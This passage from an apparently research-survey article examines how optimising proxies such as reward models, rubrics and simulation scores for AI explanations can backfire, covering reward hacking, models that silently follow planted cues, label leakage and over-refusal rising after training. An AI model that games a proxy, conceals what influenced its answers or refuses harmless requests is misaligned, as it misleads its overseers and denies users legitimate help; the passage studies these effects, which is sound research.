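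|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| 13 | 12% | 2.08 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 18% | 2.44 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 39% | 3.34 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.09 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

Quality rises at first because leaks are rare and the best of ten genuine explanations is much better than a random one. But the benefit of a larger pool shrinks quickly. Going from 50 to 100 candidates improves the best genuine explanation only from 2.25 to 2.51, while the chance of a leak rises from 39% to 63%. When a leak occurs, the winner's quality is −2 instead of about 2.5. Quality peaks at 13 candidates, and by about 80 the bank would do as well by choosing at random. The expected score keeps rising throughout, so a bank that monitored only the score would think its explanations were steadily improving.

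The earlier pool with normal errors had a weaker correlation between score and quality, about 0.71, yet a larger search always improved the result. The overall correlation is a poor guide here because it mostly reflects ordinary candidates, whereas a large search depends on the few at the top. If the leaks scored 1 instead of 5, they would almost never win in a pool of 100, and the winner's expected quality would be about 2.5. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the same point about training language models, arguing that performance depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best responses. Errors that leave the ranking unchanged do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount.

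Optimising a proxy can favour a poor explanation even when the proxy scores it only slightly above a genuine one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a language model with three possible answers to a prompt. Two are common, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears only 2% of the time and has a true acceptability of 0.4, but its proxy reward is 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the best answer. Sampling answers from the model gives an average acceptability of 0.74, while a system that fully optimises the reward always gives the rare answer, with an acceptability of 0.4.

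The numbers in the leakage example are invented, and experiments are needed to show whether real explanations leak in this way (a later section describes some). The example is also artificial in that quality would recover in a pool of several million, where a few genuine explanations would score above 5. This could not happen if the leaks already had a simulation accuracy of 100%, since no genuine explanation could score higher.

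### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of such a curve come from work on reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use their scores to improve language models. Measuring the curve requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the true quality. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores.

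They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, much as the bank picks an explanation. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original one. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it grows slowly with the number of answers. The gold score, measured from its starting point, closely followed

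$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. They chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted well.

The best-of-n formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If this curve peaked at 13 candidates, as in the leakage example, it would return to zero at about 1,900. The invented pool in that example returned to zero at about 80. So two proxies can have curves with the same general shape, and even the same peak, but very different margins for error.

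Larger reward models and more training data both allowed more optimisation before the decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger had little effect on where the peak fell. For the same improvement, reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence from the original distribution than best-of-n did. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method, but not for comparing optimisation pressure across methods.

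Luck alone cannot explain the decline, because under the normal model the gold score should have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation can then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see the adversarial mechanism, because they considered the models of the time too weak for it.

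Kwa and colleagues later examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They suggest the decline occurs because the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad, as with the leaking explanations. This fits the extremal account quite well, since unusual answers can be both hard for a reward model to judge and unpleasant to read. But Gao and colleagues used different reward models, which Kwa and colleagues note might have had heavier tails.

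### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The original experiment measured agreement with a larger reward model, which could have flaws of its own. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids this problem by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As reward models chose from more solutions, the share of correct choices again rose and then fell. This is better evidence that the pattern can affect a goal people care about.

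Optimising a proxy can also harm the goal when the proxy is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to mark answers. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved on a separate medical benchmark until about step 240, when its score peaked at 31.2%. The benchmark score then fell by a few percentage points while the rubric score rose to 72%. The decline was larger in a similar run on science questions, which lost 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

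A more capable judge does not necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's answers to medical prompts before and after training, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. With a rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without one they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance. All the judges were language models, so the result does not establish which answers doctors or patients would prefer. It does suggest that a better simulator will not help much with explanations if the prediction questions leave out what the reader needs to know.

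Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible curves for methods such as best-of-n: true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In their experiments with small reward models, selecting with some proxies lowered the gold score from the start, so it was best not to select at all. They also state a theorem that the curve can turn at most once, but this can't hold for every relationship between score and quality. The curve in the leakage example turns twice if the pool is large enough, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a rise, a fall and a second rise in a simulation with another type of heavy-tailed error.

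Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, a proxy learned from $D$ comparisons cannot improve expected quality by more than roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pD)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pD)$, further optimisation has no more information to draw on. They recommend letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pD)$, because a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks over-optimisation.

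They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($D$). The highest gold score grew almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log D}$. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as much data increased $\sqrt{\log D}$ by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, $\log D$ fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The theorem limits the possible gain but does not predict how steep any decline will be. It would apply most directly to explanations if developers trained a simulator on human judgements and then optimised against it. Simulation accuracy does not usually come from such comparisons, so the formula cannot yet provide a limit for it.

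### Predicting the turning point

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance the point at which optimising a proxy starts to harm the true goal. Finding that point would require knowing the tail of the error, the difference between the proxy and the goal, and people use a proxy precisely because they can't write the goal down. Maier et al. conclude that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems and call for a limit on how far developers optimise them.

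The first part of this argument is more convincing than the second. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but it does not make a heavy tail likely, and the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, in their setting, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It establishes that there is a useful range of capability, but not where that range ends for a particular system.

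A developer can still look for the turning point by measuring true quality alongside the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing how strongly to select needs a sample of outputs scored on both. With such a sample, the bank could calculate how good the winning explanation would be with 10, 20 or 100 candidates and stop before quality fell. It would need a measure of quality other than simulation accuracy, such as whether officers who read the explanations make better lending decisions. The sample would also have to be large enough, because a problem that affects 1% of explanations can easily be absent from a sample of fifty. The result would apply only to the method that produced the sample, since a newly trained explanation writer might leak far more often than the old one.

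## Training explanations to raise simulation accuracy

Training a language model to write explanations that score well can raise simulation accuracy in two ways. The explanations may become more informative, or the task model may change so that its answers are easier to predict even without an explanation. The score alone cannot show which happened, but recent experiments included enough measurements to tell in several cases.

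### Early attempts

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's performance to search for an interpretable model. They trained hundreds of decision trees that were accurate enough for a task, then asked machine learning researchers to work out what a given tree would output. Trees scored higher when people answered faster. After each round, Lage and colleagues used a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next tree to test. Response times fell over ten rounds on both datasets, one about poisonous mushrooms and one about income. A decision tree is its own explanation, so the search changed the task model as well as its explanation.

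The researchers also simulated optimising the wrong proxy. They compared four proxies that developers can compute without asking anyone, including the number of nodes in a tree and the number of features it uses. The best tree by one proxy could rank far down by another. Measuring the right quantity on a small sample of inputs could work better than measuring the wrong one precisely. In the experiments with people, the search settled on a tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom dataset, but on one with few features for the income dataset.

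In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a program in place of human simulators. They jointly trained a task model, which answered questions and wrote explanations, and a simulator, which predicted the task model's answers. They rewarded the task model when the simulator succeeded and penalised it for label leakage. The results were weak. The more stable of two training methods produced only one statistically significant change in the leakage-adjusted score out of four. In that case the score rose from −15.8 to −10.1, so the explanations still misled the simulator on balance. The other method, reinforcement learning, was unstable, and in one case the simulator's accuracy fell from 92% to 77%.

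### How Counterfactual Simulation Training works

Language models have since become much better at writing and reading explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models with up to 235 billion parameters. They treat the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, as the explanation.

The method starts with pairs of questions, which are built in two ways. In the first, the researchers add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and pair it with the same question without the cue. In the second, a language model writes a related question, for instance by reversing the original or altering the evidence. The researchers select these related questions so that the simulator's own answer differs from the task model's, and the simulator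 has to rely on the explanation.

The task model answers both the original question and the changed one. The simulator, another language model, reads the original question with the task model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the task model's answer to the changed question. It also makes this prediction without seeing the reasoning. The reasoning is helpful if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and harmful if it does the reverse.

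When the simulator predicts wrongly, an untrained copy of the task model sees both questions and both answers, and has ten attempts to rewrite the reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. For planted cues, the researchers also prescribe what to write. If the cue changed the answer, the new reasoning must argue for the answer the model gives without the cue, then say that the model is changing its answer because of the cue. If the cue made no difference, the reasoning must say so.

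The model then learns to imitate reasoning that worked and avoid reasoning that failed. Let $x$ be the original question, $r^+$ and $y^+$ the reasoning and answer from a successful example, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ those from a failed one. Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss is

$$L = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R \log\bigl(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\bigr).$$

The first term falls as the successful text becomes more probable, and the second falls as the failed text becomes less probable. The weight $R$ is 5 for reasoning that was helpful or harmful in the sense above. The process repeats for up to six rounds.

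Reasoning can only be helpful when the simulator would otherwise have been wrong, and with planted cues this mostly happens when the cue has changed the model's answer. A large weight therefore rewards the model for following cues as well as for admitting that it did, and can make it more suggestible. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of the cues roughly constant in the larger models.

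### Planted cues and generic questions

The training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 35% of questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. A simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right about 65% of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts therefore scored the simulator by

$$\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers recognised}},$$

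which gives that simulator a score of 0. Training raised the score by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

These are real gains in information. Without the reasoning, the simulator predicted the model's answers about as well after training as before, so the answers themselves had not become easier to predict. The low rate of false alarms also shows that the model does not simply attribute every answer to the cue. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut when her husband had been saving it, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model called the act minor and agreed with her. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, then wrote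 that it would adjust its response to fit her view.

The benefit extended to cues and subjects that were not in the training data. A smaller model trained on MMLU improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions. When Hase and Potts instead described the test to a Qwen model in its prompt, its score rose by only about 11 points, compared with about 36 from training.

What the improved reasoning reveals about the model before training is less clear. Because a model writes its reasoning before its answer, training can change how it reaches the answer as well as how it describes the process. One physics question included a hidden note marking a wrong option as correct. The untrained model wrote only that this option was right. The trained model worked out the correct answer, noticed the note, and chose the wrong option because of it. This reasoning may accurately describe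 a process that the model learned during training. It is still useful to anyone monitoring the trained model, although that model gives the same wrong answer as the untrained one.

The gains on generic questions were much smaller, at about 2 points of simulation accuracy, and accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. The gains may be smaller partly because the model cannot foresee what will change in the question. In a further experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue in the changed question, so the model had to explain how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It could only guess which cue to discuss, and a remark about an answer key did not help the simulator when the changed question quoted a professor. Karvonen and colleagues take the contrast between 35 points and 2 as evidence that results from planted hints may overstate performance elsewhere.

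Even with planted cues, the method helped little when the cue argued against an option, for example by marking it as incorrect. Training a Qwen model on these dissuading cues raised its score only from 53% to 57%, whereas training on cues in favour of an option raised it from 34% to 72%. The model fitted the dissuading examples in its training data perfectly but did not generalise to new questions with the same cues. Hase and Potts suggest that language models' difficulty with negation may be responsible.

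Training usually lowered accuracy on the tasks themselves by 1 to 2 points. Hase and Potts did not reward correct answers, and they expect that doing so would prevent the drop.

### When the answers become easier to predict

Only some of the small gains on generic questions came from better explanations. The simulation gain rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on one set of ethics questions. On another set of ethics questions and a set of legal questions, the simulator improved because it could predict the answers better without the reasoning. Hase and Potts conclude that training had made the model's answers more consistent.

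A change like this can easily be mistaken for better explanation. The loan officers predicted 70 of 100 recommendations correctly without explanations and 79 with them. If the bank retrains the task model and these figures become 76 and 85, simulation accuracy with explanations rises by 6 points, but the explanations still add only 9 correct predictions. The normalised gain also rises, from 0.30 to 9/24, or about 0.38, because fewer mistakes remain to be corrected. The plain simulation gain stays at 0.09, as it should if the explanations have not improved.

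Training could have changed the model's answers as well as its reasoning, because the loss covered both. The training data also included some of the model's answers to the changed questions. Hase and Potts added these to keep the answers stable, but they may also have made the answers more consistent.

Greater consistency can be a benefit in itself, since a loan officer may reasonably prefer a model that treats similar applicants alike. But a model that refuses every applicant is perfectly consistent, and officers could predict its decisions with 100% accuracy without any explanation.

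When training changes a model's behaviour, its explanations may describe either the old behaviour or the new. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to state how their answers would change without a particular cue, such as a hint or a description of the user. The target explanations described the model before training, but training also changed its behaviour. When the researchers penalised these changes, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its old behaviour. Where the two called for different explanations, the model described its current behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on the three tasks. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Limiting changes in behaviour therefore helped the model describe its current behaviour, as well as making the score easier to interpret.

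### Rewriting and reinforcement learning

Hase and Potts also compared rewriting with reinforcement learning alone, using the same reward for both. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight versions of its reasoning for each question and learned from their scores. The model reached a score of 78% in two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten hours with reinforcement learning alone. On cues that were absent from training, rewriting reached 81%, while reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%.

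Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning, from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting shortened it slightly, to 133. Hase and Potts infer that longer reasoning tended to score better and that reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency. That is plausible, since a longer text has more chances to mention the cue. The extra length is a side effect of optimisation that gives the reader more to get through. It wasn't needed for a high score, since rewriting scored higher without it.

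The comparison doesn't show that rewriting is generally a safer way to optimise the same proxy, because the rewriter was given a description of the planted cue and told what to write, while reinforcement learning had to discover a good explanation from the score. In ordinary use, a developer rarely knows what influenced an answer. On generic questions, where the instructions did not identify a cause, rewriting succeeded only 70 to 80% of the time, against nearly 100% for planted cues. Hase and Potts therefore combined it with reinforcement learning for those questions.

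### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice between explanation and behaviour explicit. It trains a language model's general statements about itself. One prompt might ask the model how it handles requests involving discrimination, while another makes such a request. The model writes each reply without seeing the other, and a scoring function measures how well the two agree.

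The researchers can then train either side. In explanation training, the model writes several statements, and reinforcement learning favours those that best fit a sample of its behaviour. In behaviour training, it writes several responses to a request, and reinforcement learning favours those that best fit its stated rule. A weight $\lambda$ combines the two:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

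Suppose a lending model's explanations state that it ignores postcodes, but it refuses everyone from certain districts. Explanation training could make the explanations accurate by teaching the model to report that it uses postcodes. Behaviour training could also make them accurate, by teaching it to stop using postcodes, and only this would help the applicants.

Pres and colleagues describe a policy that is easy to predict but poor, in which a model refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Such a model would turn away a student writing about the atomic bomb but help someone who wanted to make a poison. An accurate statement of the rule would still help an auditor see where the model refuses too much or too little. Explanation training could produce that statement without making the policy worse. Behaviour training could be harmful, because a model that happened to state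 the rule would be rewarded for obeying it. Pres and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this risk, that training may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words.

### Biased coins

Their first experiment used a score that is hard to exploit. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to generate flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. The training data included flips of every coin but stated the probability for only 50 of them. They tested whether the model could learn to report the probabilities that governed its own output.

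If the model generated $h$ heads and $t$ tails and reported a probability $p$ of heads, its score was

$$\frac{h \log p + t \log(1-p)}{h+t}.$$

For 70 heads in 100 flips, a report of 0.7 scores −0.61, while reports of 0.5 and 0.9 score −0.69 and −0.76. The score is highest when the report matches the share of heads, so if the flips are fixed, only a more accurate report can improve it. If the flips could change, a model could improve its score more easily by making every coin land heads and reporting a probability of 1, which would give a perfect score of 0. Pres and colleagues largely prevented this by updating only the explanations and penalising changes in the flips.

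The researchers measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect reports, 0 for reports no better than giving the average for every coin, and negative for anything worse. Self-CTRL trained the model on 40 of the coins whose probabilities it had never seen. On these, $R^2$ rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On ten further coins that they left out of this stage, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model that had learned the correct probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten.

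This is the clearest gain in information from either method. The score rewards the accuracy the researchers wanted, and the improvement extended to coins outside the training set. But ten coins is a small test, and few real explanations can be scored this reliably.

### Rules about refusing requests

The second experiment concerned written rules about when a model would refuse a request. No formula can score such a rule, so a jury of eight copies of Llama, each instructed to take a different ethical view, judged whether the model's response followed the rule it had stated.

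To test the result, Pres and colleagues gave the model's stated rules to an outside auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The auditor wrote new requests that the model should refuse under those rules, and others that it should answer. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests the auditor expected it to refuse. After explanation training, it refused 92%, and it answered 99% of the requests the auditor expected it to answer.

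Some of this improvement may have come from rules that described easier cases. One request asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to pursue. The model wrote the policy, and the jury found this inconsistent with its original rule for requests about human control over AI, which concerned statements about the model's own inner workings. After explanation training, the rule for the same category prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems, suicide methods and instructions for physical harm. The model still wrote the policy, but all eight jurors now judged this consistent with the rule. An auditor who used such a rule to write requests for the model to refuse would probably ask for something extreme, which most safety-trained models would refuse anyway. The researchers also chose their training settings using a smaller version of this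 test, so the 92% figure may be somewhat inflated.

A separate test used 400 borderline requests to avoid the problem of easy cases. Gemini wrote the requests without seeing the model's rules, then predicted the model's response to each, with and without the relevant rule. The table gives the accuracy without the rule, the normalised gain, and the accuracy with the rule, which is calculated from the other two.

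| Training | Accuracy without the rule | Normalised gain | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | −0.09 | 71% |
| Explanation | 73% | 0.81 | 95% |
| Behaviour | 79% | −0.29 | 72% |

Explanation training produced a large gain, and without the rule the model was about as predictable as before, so the rules had become more informative, at least to Gemini. But the information may have been quite simple. A rule that prohibits only extreme content implies that the model will answer nearly everything else. If the model answered most of the 400 requests, that one fact could account for much of the gain. An auditor would benefit from knowing it, but would learn little about how the model treats discrimination, privacy or human control over AI.

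Behaviour training had the opposite effect. The model became easier to predict without its rules, and the rules made Gemini's predictions worse. Pres and colleagues explain that the original rules were vague, so training the model to follow them pushed it towards generally cautious behaviour that an outsider would expect anyway. The model also became safer, as the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%. This is an improvement in behaviour, but it is not evidence of better explanations. The model also refused more harmless requests from ordinary users, with refusals rising from 1% to 10%.

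Mixed training, with both sides weighted equally, achieved a normalised gain of 0.66 and reduced successful attacks to 3.5%. A developer can therefore get much of both benefits, but needs to measure explanation and behaviour separately.

Pres and colleagues had to prevent several trivial solutions. During development, models often gave "be safe" as their rule for every kind of request, which a jury could reconcile with almost any response. A model could also give a rule of refusing every request and then follow it. The researchers asked for rules with specific conditions, used jurors with conflicting views, and rewarded the behaviour-trained models for engaging with requests when the rule did not require refusal.

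These measures worked less well for Qwen3 8B, which refused so few of the training requests that almost any permissive rule fitted its behaviour. Its consistency score rose, but its rules did little to help the auditor predict refusals. For a model like this, the training data would need more requests that it refuses.

### Human readers

Neither Hase and Potts nor Pres and colleagues tested whether people could predict the models better after training. Language models did all the simulating, judging and auditing. Earlier work by Hase and colleagues gives a reason for caution. When three of the researchers took the simulator's role, they predicted people's answers better than the program did, but the models' answers worse. The average difference was about 13 percentage points. They warned that training a task model and a simulator together might widen this gap, because the two could develop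 a way of communicating that people do not share.

Self-CTRL provides some reassurance, since its explanations were trained with a jury of Llama models and also helped Gemini. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in realistic conversations, the explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones.

The gains on planted cues seem likely to carry over to people, because anyone can understand an explanation that states the model deferred to a professor. The gains on generic questions are much less certain to carry over. An extra point or so of simulation gain is too small to detect without thousands of predictions, and a person might lose it by reading less carefully.

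## High simulation scores without an explanation of the model

A simulator can predict a task model well without learning how it works. The explanation may leak the answer, which raises both simulation accuracy and simulation gain because the simulator does better with the explanation than without it. The simulator may also know the subject well enough to work out the answer unaided. Its accuracy is then high with or without the explanation, so its gain may be close to zero even if the explanation is good.

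### Label leakage

Suppose the task model refuses a loan application and the bank tests two notes about the decision. One reads "This application is too risky to approve". The other reads "The applicant started a new job four months ago, and the model gives that a lot of weight". An officer who reads the first note will correctly predict a refusal without opening the file, but will learn nothing that helps with the next application. The second note is less decisive, since the rest of the file might outweigh a recent job change, but it should help the officer predict decisions on other applicants who have just changed jobs.

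People usually reveal their answer when they explain it, so leakage is not always a fault. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time on SNLI. Discarding every explanation that leaks would therefore discard most of the explanations people write. In one example, a model was asked what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard. It chose exhaustion and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. This explanation gives away the answer, but it also connects the answer to the question.

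Hase and colleagues instead separated the explanations that leak from those that do not. Their simulator, a language model called T5, made three predictions for each example: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it was right from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. Let $g_i$ be 1 if adding the explanation to the question corrects a wrong prediction, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 otherwise. With $n_1$ leaking explanations and $n_0$ others, the leakage-adjusted score is

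$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{not leaking}} g_i + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{leaking}} g_i\right).$$

Suppose 80 of the bank's 100 notes leak. Without notes, the officers predict 70% of the recommendations correctly in each group. With notes, they predict all 80 correctly in the leaking group but 12 of 20 in the other. The ordinary simulation gain is 22 percentage points. The adjusted score is 10 points, the average of a 30-point gain in the leaking group and a 10-point loss in the other. The notes that do not leak make up a fifth of the total but count for half of the adjusted score, so gains from leaks are less likely to mask the harm these notes do.

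The adjustment can change which model scores higher. On the common-sense questions, Hase and colleagues compared a model that answered first and justified its answer afterwards with one that wrote a justification for every option before choosing. The simulator predicted the first model's answers more accurately (92% against 89%), but the first model's adjusted score was lower (−1.3 against 10.3). On SNLI, the simulator predicted the first model's answers 99.97% of the time, yet the adjusted score was 4.3, with a margin of error almost as large.

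Explanations that leak the answer still get some credit, because merely stating the answer raises the gain in the leaking group. One question asked where John had found his old water hose, given that it was near his car. The model's explanation was that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". This gives away the answer and its reason is false, but it scored the maximum of 1 because T5 had predicted wrongly without it.

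The adjusted score is also unstable when almost every explanation leaks. For human explanations on SNLI, half of the score depends on the 3% that do not leak. The score was 4.3 with T5 as the simulator and −1.1 with RoBERTa, another language model. Retraining everything with different random seeds changed one model's score from −15.8 to −5.6 with one seed and −4.7 with another. The same model's score rose from −15.8 to −10.1 after optimisation, which was the only significant improvement in those experiments. Changing the seed made a larger difference, so this improvement is weak evidence that the optimisation worked.

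Three of the researchers also acted as simulators on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but the resulting scores for individual explanations correlated less well (0.29). The researchers could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 classed as not leaking. A program can therefore underestimate how much an explanation gives away to a person.

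### Simulators that solve the task themselves

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested whether language-model simulators need explanations. The models being simulated were text classifiers that sorted biographies by occupation, news by topic, film reviews by sentiment, and short messages by emotion. A simulator read a description of the task and, in most versions of the test, 20 examples with the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's output on 20 new texts. Some versions included explanations with the examples, but no version included explanations for the new texts.

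The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. The first described concepts (patterns in the classifier's internal activity) using the words that triggered them most strongly. The second used LIME to highlight influential words. The third gave reasons written by a small language model rather than by the classifier, so it is unclear how much they could have revealed about the classifier.

The classifier had misclassified half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct class should score about 50%. But on several datasets, simulators scored above 70% after seeing only the task description and the class names, which requires reproducing at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The simulators presumably made the same mistakes themselves, since an ambiguous biography can mislead two models in the same way. On one set of film reviews, the simulators' predictions matched the correct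 class almost every time, whatever the prompt contained, so they were rating the reviews rather than reproducing the classifier's errors.

With Qwen 3.5 9B as the simulator, explanations using concepts and highlighted words produced statistically significant gains in simulation scores, but the gains were small compared with the variation between datasets and runs. Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4 showed a similar pattern, and the three simulators agreed on about 85% of their predictions. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, possibly because it was less capable.

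Explanations of very different quality could produce the same score. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the person being a dentist, while another listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified" as evidence for it. The simulator averaged 71.2% with both. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even where it disagreed did not solve the problem and generally lowered the scores.

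The researchers propose the shortcut hypothesis, which holds that simulators rely mostly on prior knowledge of the task and that explanations cause only small changes. They caution that the results do not establish that simulators ignore explanations, since the explanations may have added little to that prior knowledge. A language model with prior knowledge of dentists' work gains nothing from a list of dental words, even if it takes the list into account. The researchers consider a shared flaw in the test more plausible than separate failures by three kinds of explanation, but they do not rule out the latter.

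Other evidence suggests that simulators do use explanations when they can't already predict the model's answers well. In these experiments, the clearest gains came from messages with easily confused labels, such as anger, annoyance and neutral, where the simulators did worse unaided. In Chen and colleagues' earlier test, making models argue for answers they had rejected cut the precision of readers' predictions by more than half, so the readers must have used the explanations. However, those readers were told to answer only what the explanation implied, whereas the simulators here could rely on their own knowledge.

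### Hiding the names of the classes

An obvious remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1" and "Class 2". The simulator can still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it has to work out from the examples and explanations which label the classifier gives to surgeons.

This remedy introduces a new kind of leakage. To demonstrate it, the researchers added a baseline whose only concepts were the class names. When the classifier put a biography in Class 0, the explanation named "surgeon" as the concept behind the prediction. This contains no information about which features of a biography the classifier uses, but it reveals what Class 0 means, so the simulator can solve the task as before. The baseline outperformed every real concept method.

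Removing the class names from the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem. Readers could identify the surgeons from "operating theatre" almost as easily as from "surgeon", and a good explanation of how the classifier recognises surgeons might well include that phrase. The hidden-name test therefore cannot easily distinguish an explanation that describes the classifier from one that only translates its labels.

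The researchers recommend including a leaking baseline like this one, so that a method has to beat it before its score counts as evidence of a good explanation. They also recommend:

- testing on more of the task model's errors, where knowledge of the subject is less useful
- choosing new or difficult tasks that simulators cannot easily solve from what they already know
- using several simulators, reporting each one's results separately, and preferring the more capable ones
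- running enough repetitions for stable estimates, and reporting the size of each effect as well as its significance.

Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters, did not reason before answering, and were probably familiar with the datasets. Larger simulators might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve the task better unaided, which would leave less for explanations to add.

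### People and language models as readers

Human judges might be an alternative if language models bypass explanations. In Hong and Roth's general-knowledge experiment, however, explanations raised the accuracy of the 28 volunteers by only 2 percentage points, compared with about 31 and 15 points for two language-model judges. Part of this difference comes from the scoring.

The volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often but knew little about explainable AI. They read a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without seeing its explanation and later with it. Each of the 50 starting questions had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three, and the other four were systematic edits, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, changing "all" to "some", adding a relevant fact, or reversing an assumption.

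The volunteers had to answer yes or no every time, but the judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as wrong. The table shows the judges' results for GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, on follow-up questions that GPT-4 also wrote.

| Judge | Explanation | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 57% | 84% | 48% |
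| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 91% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 77% | 86% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92% | 88% | 81% |

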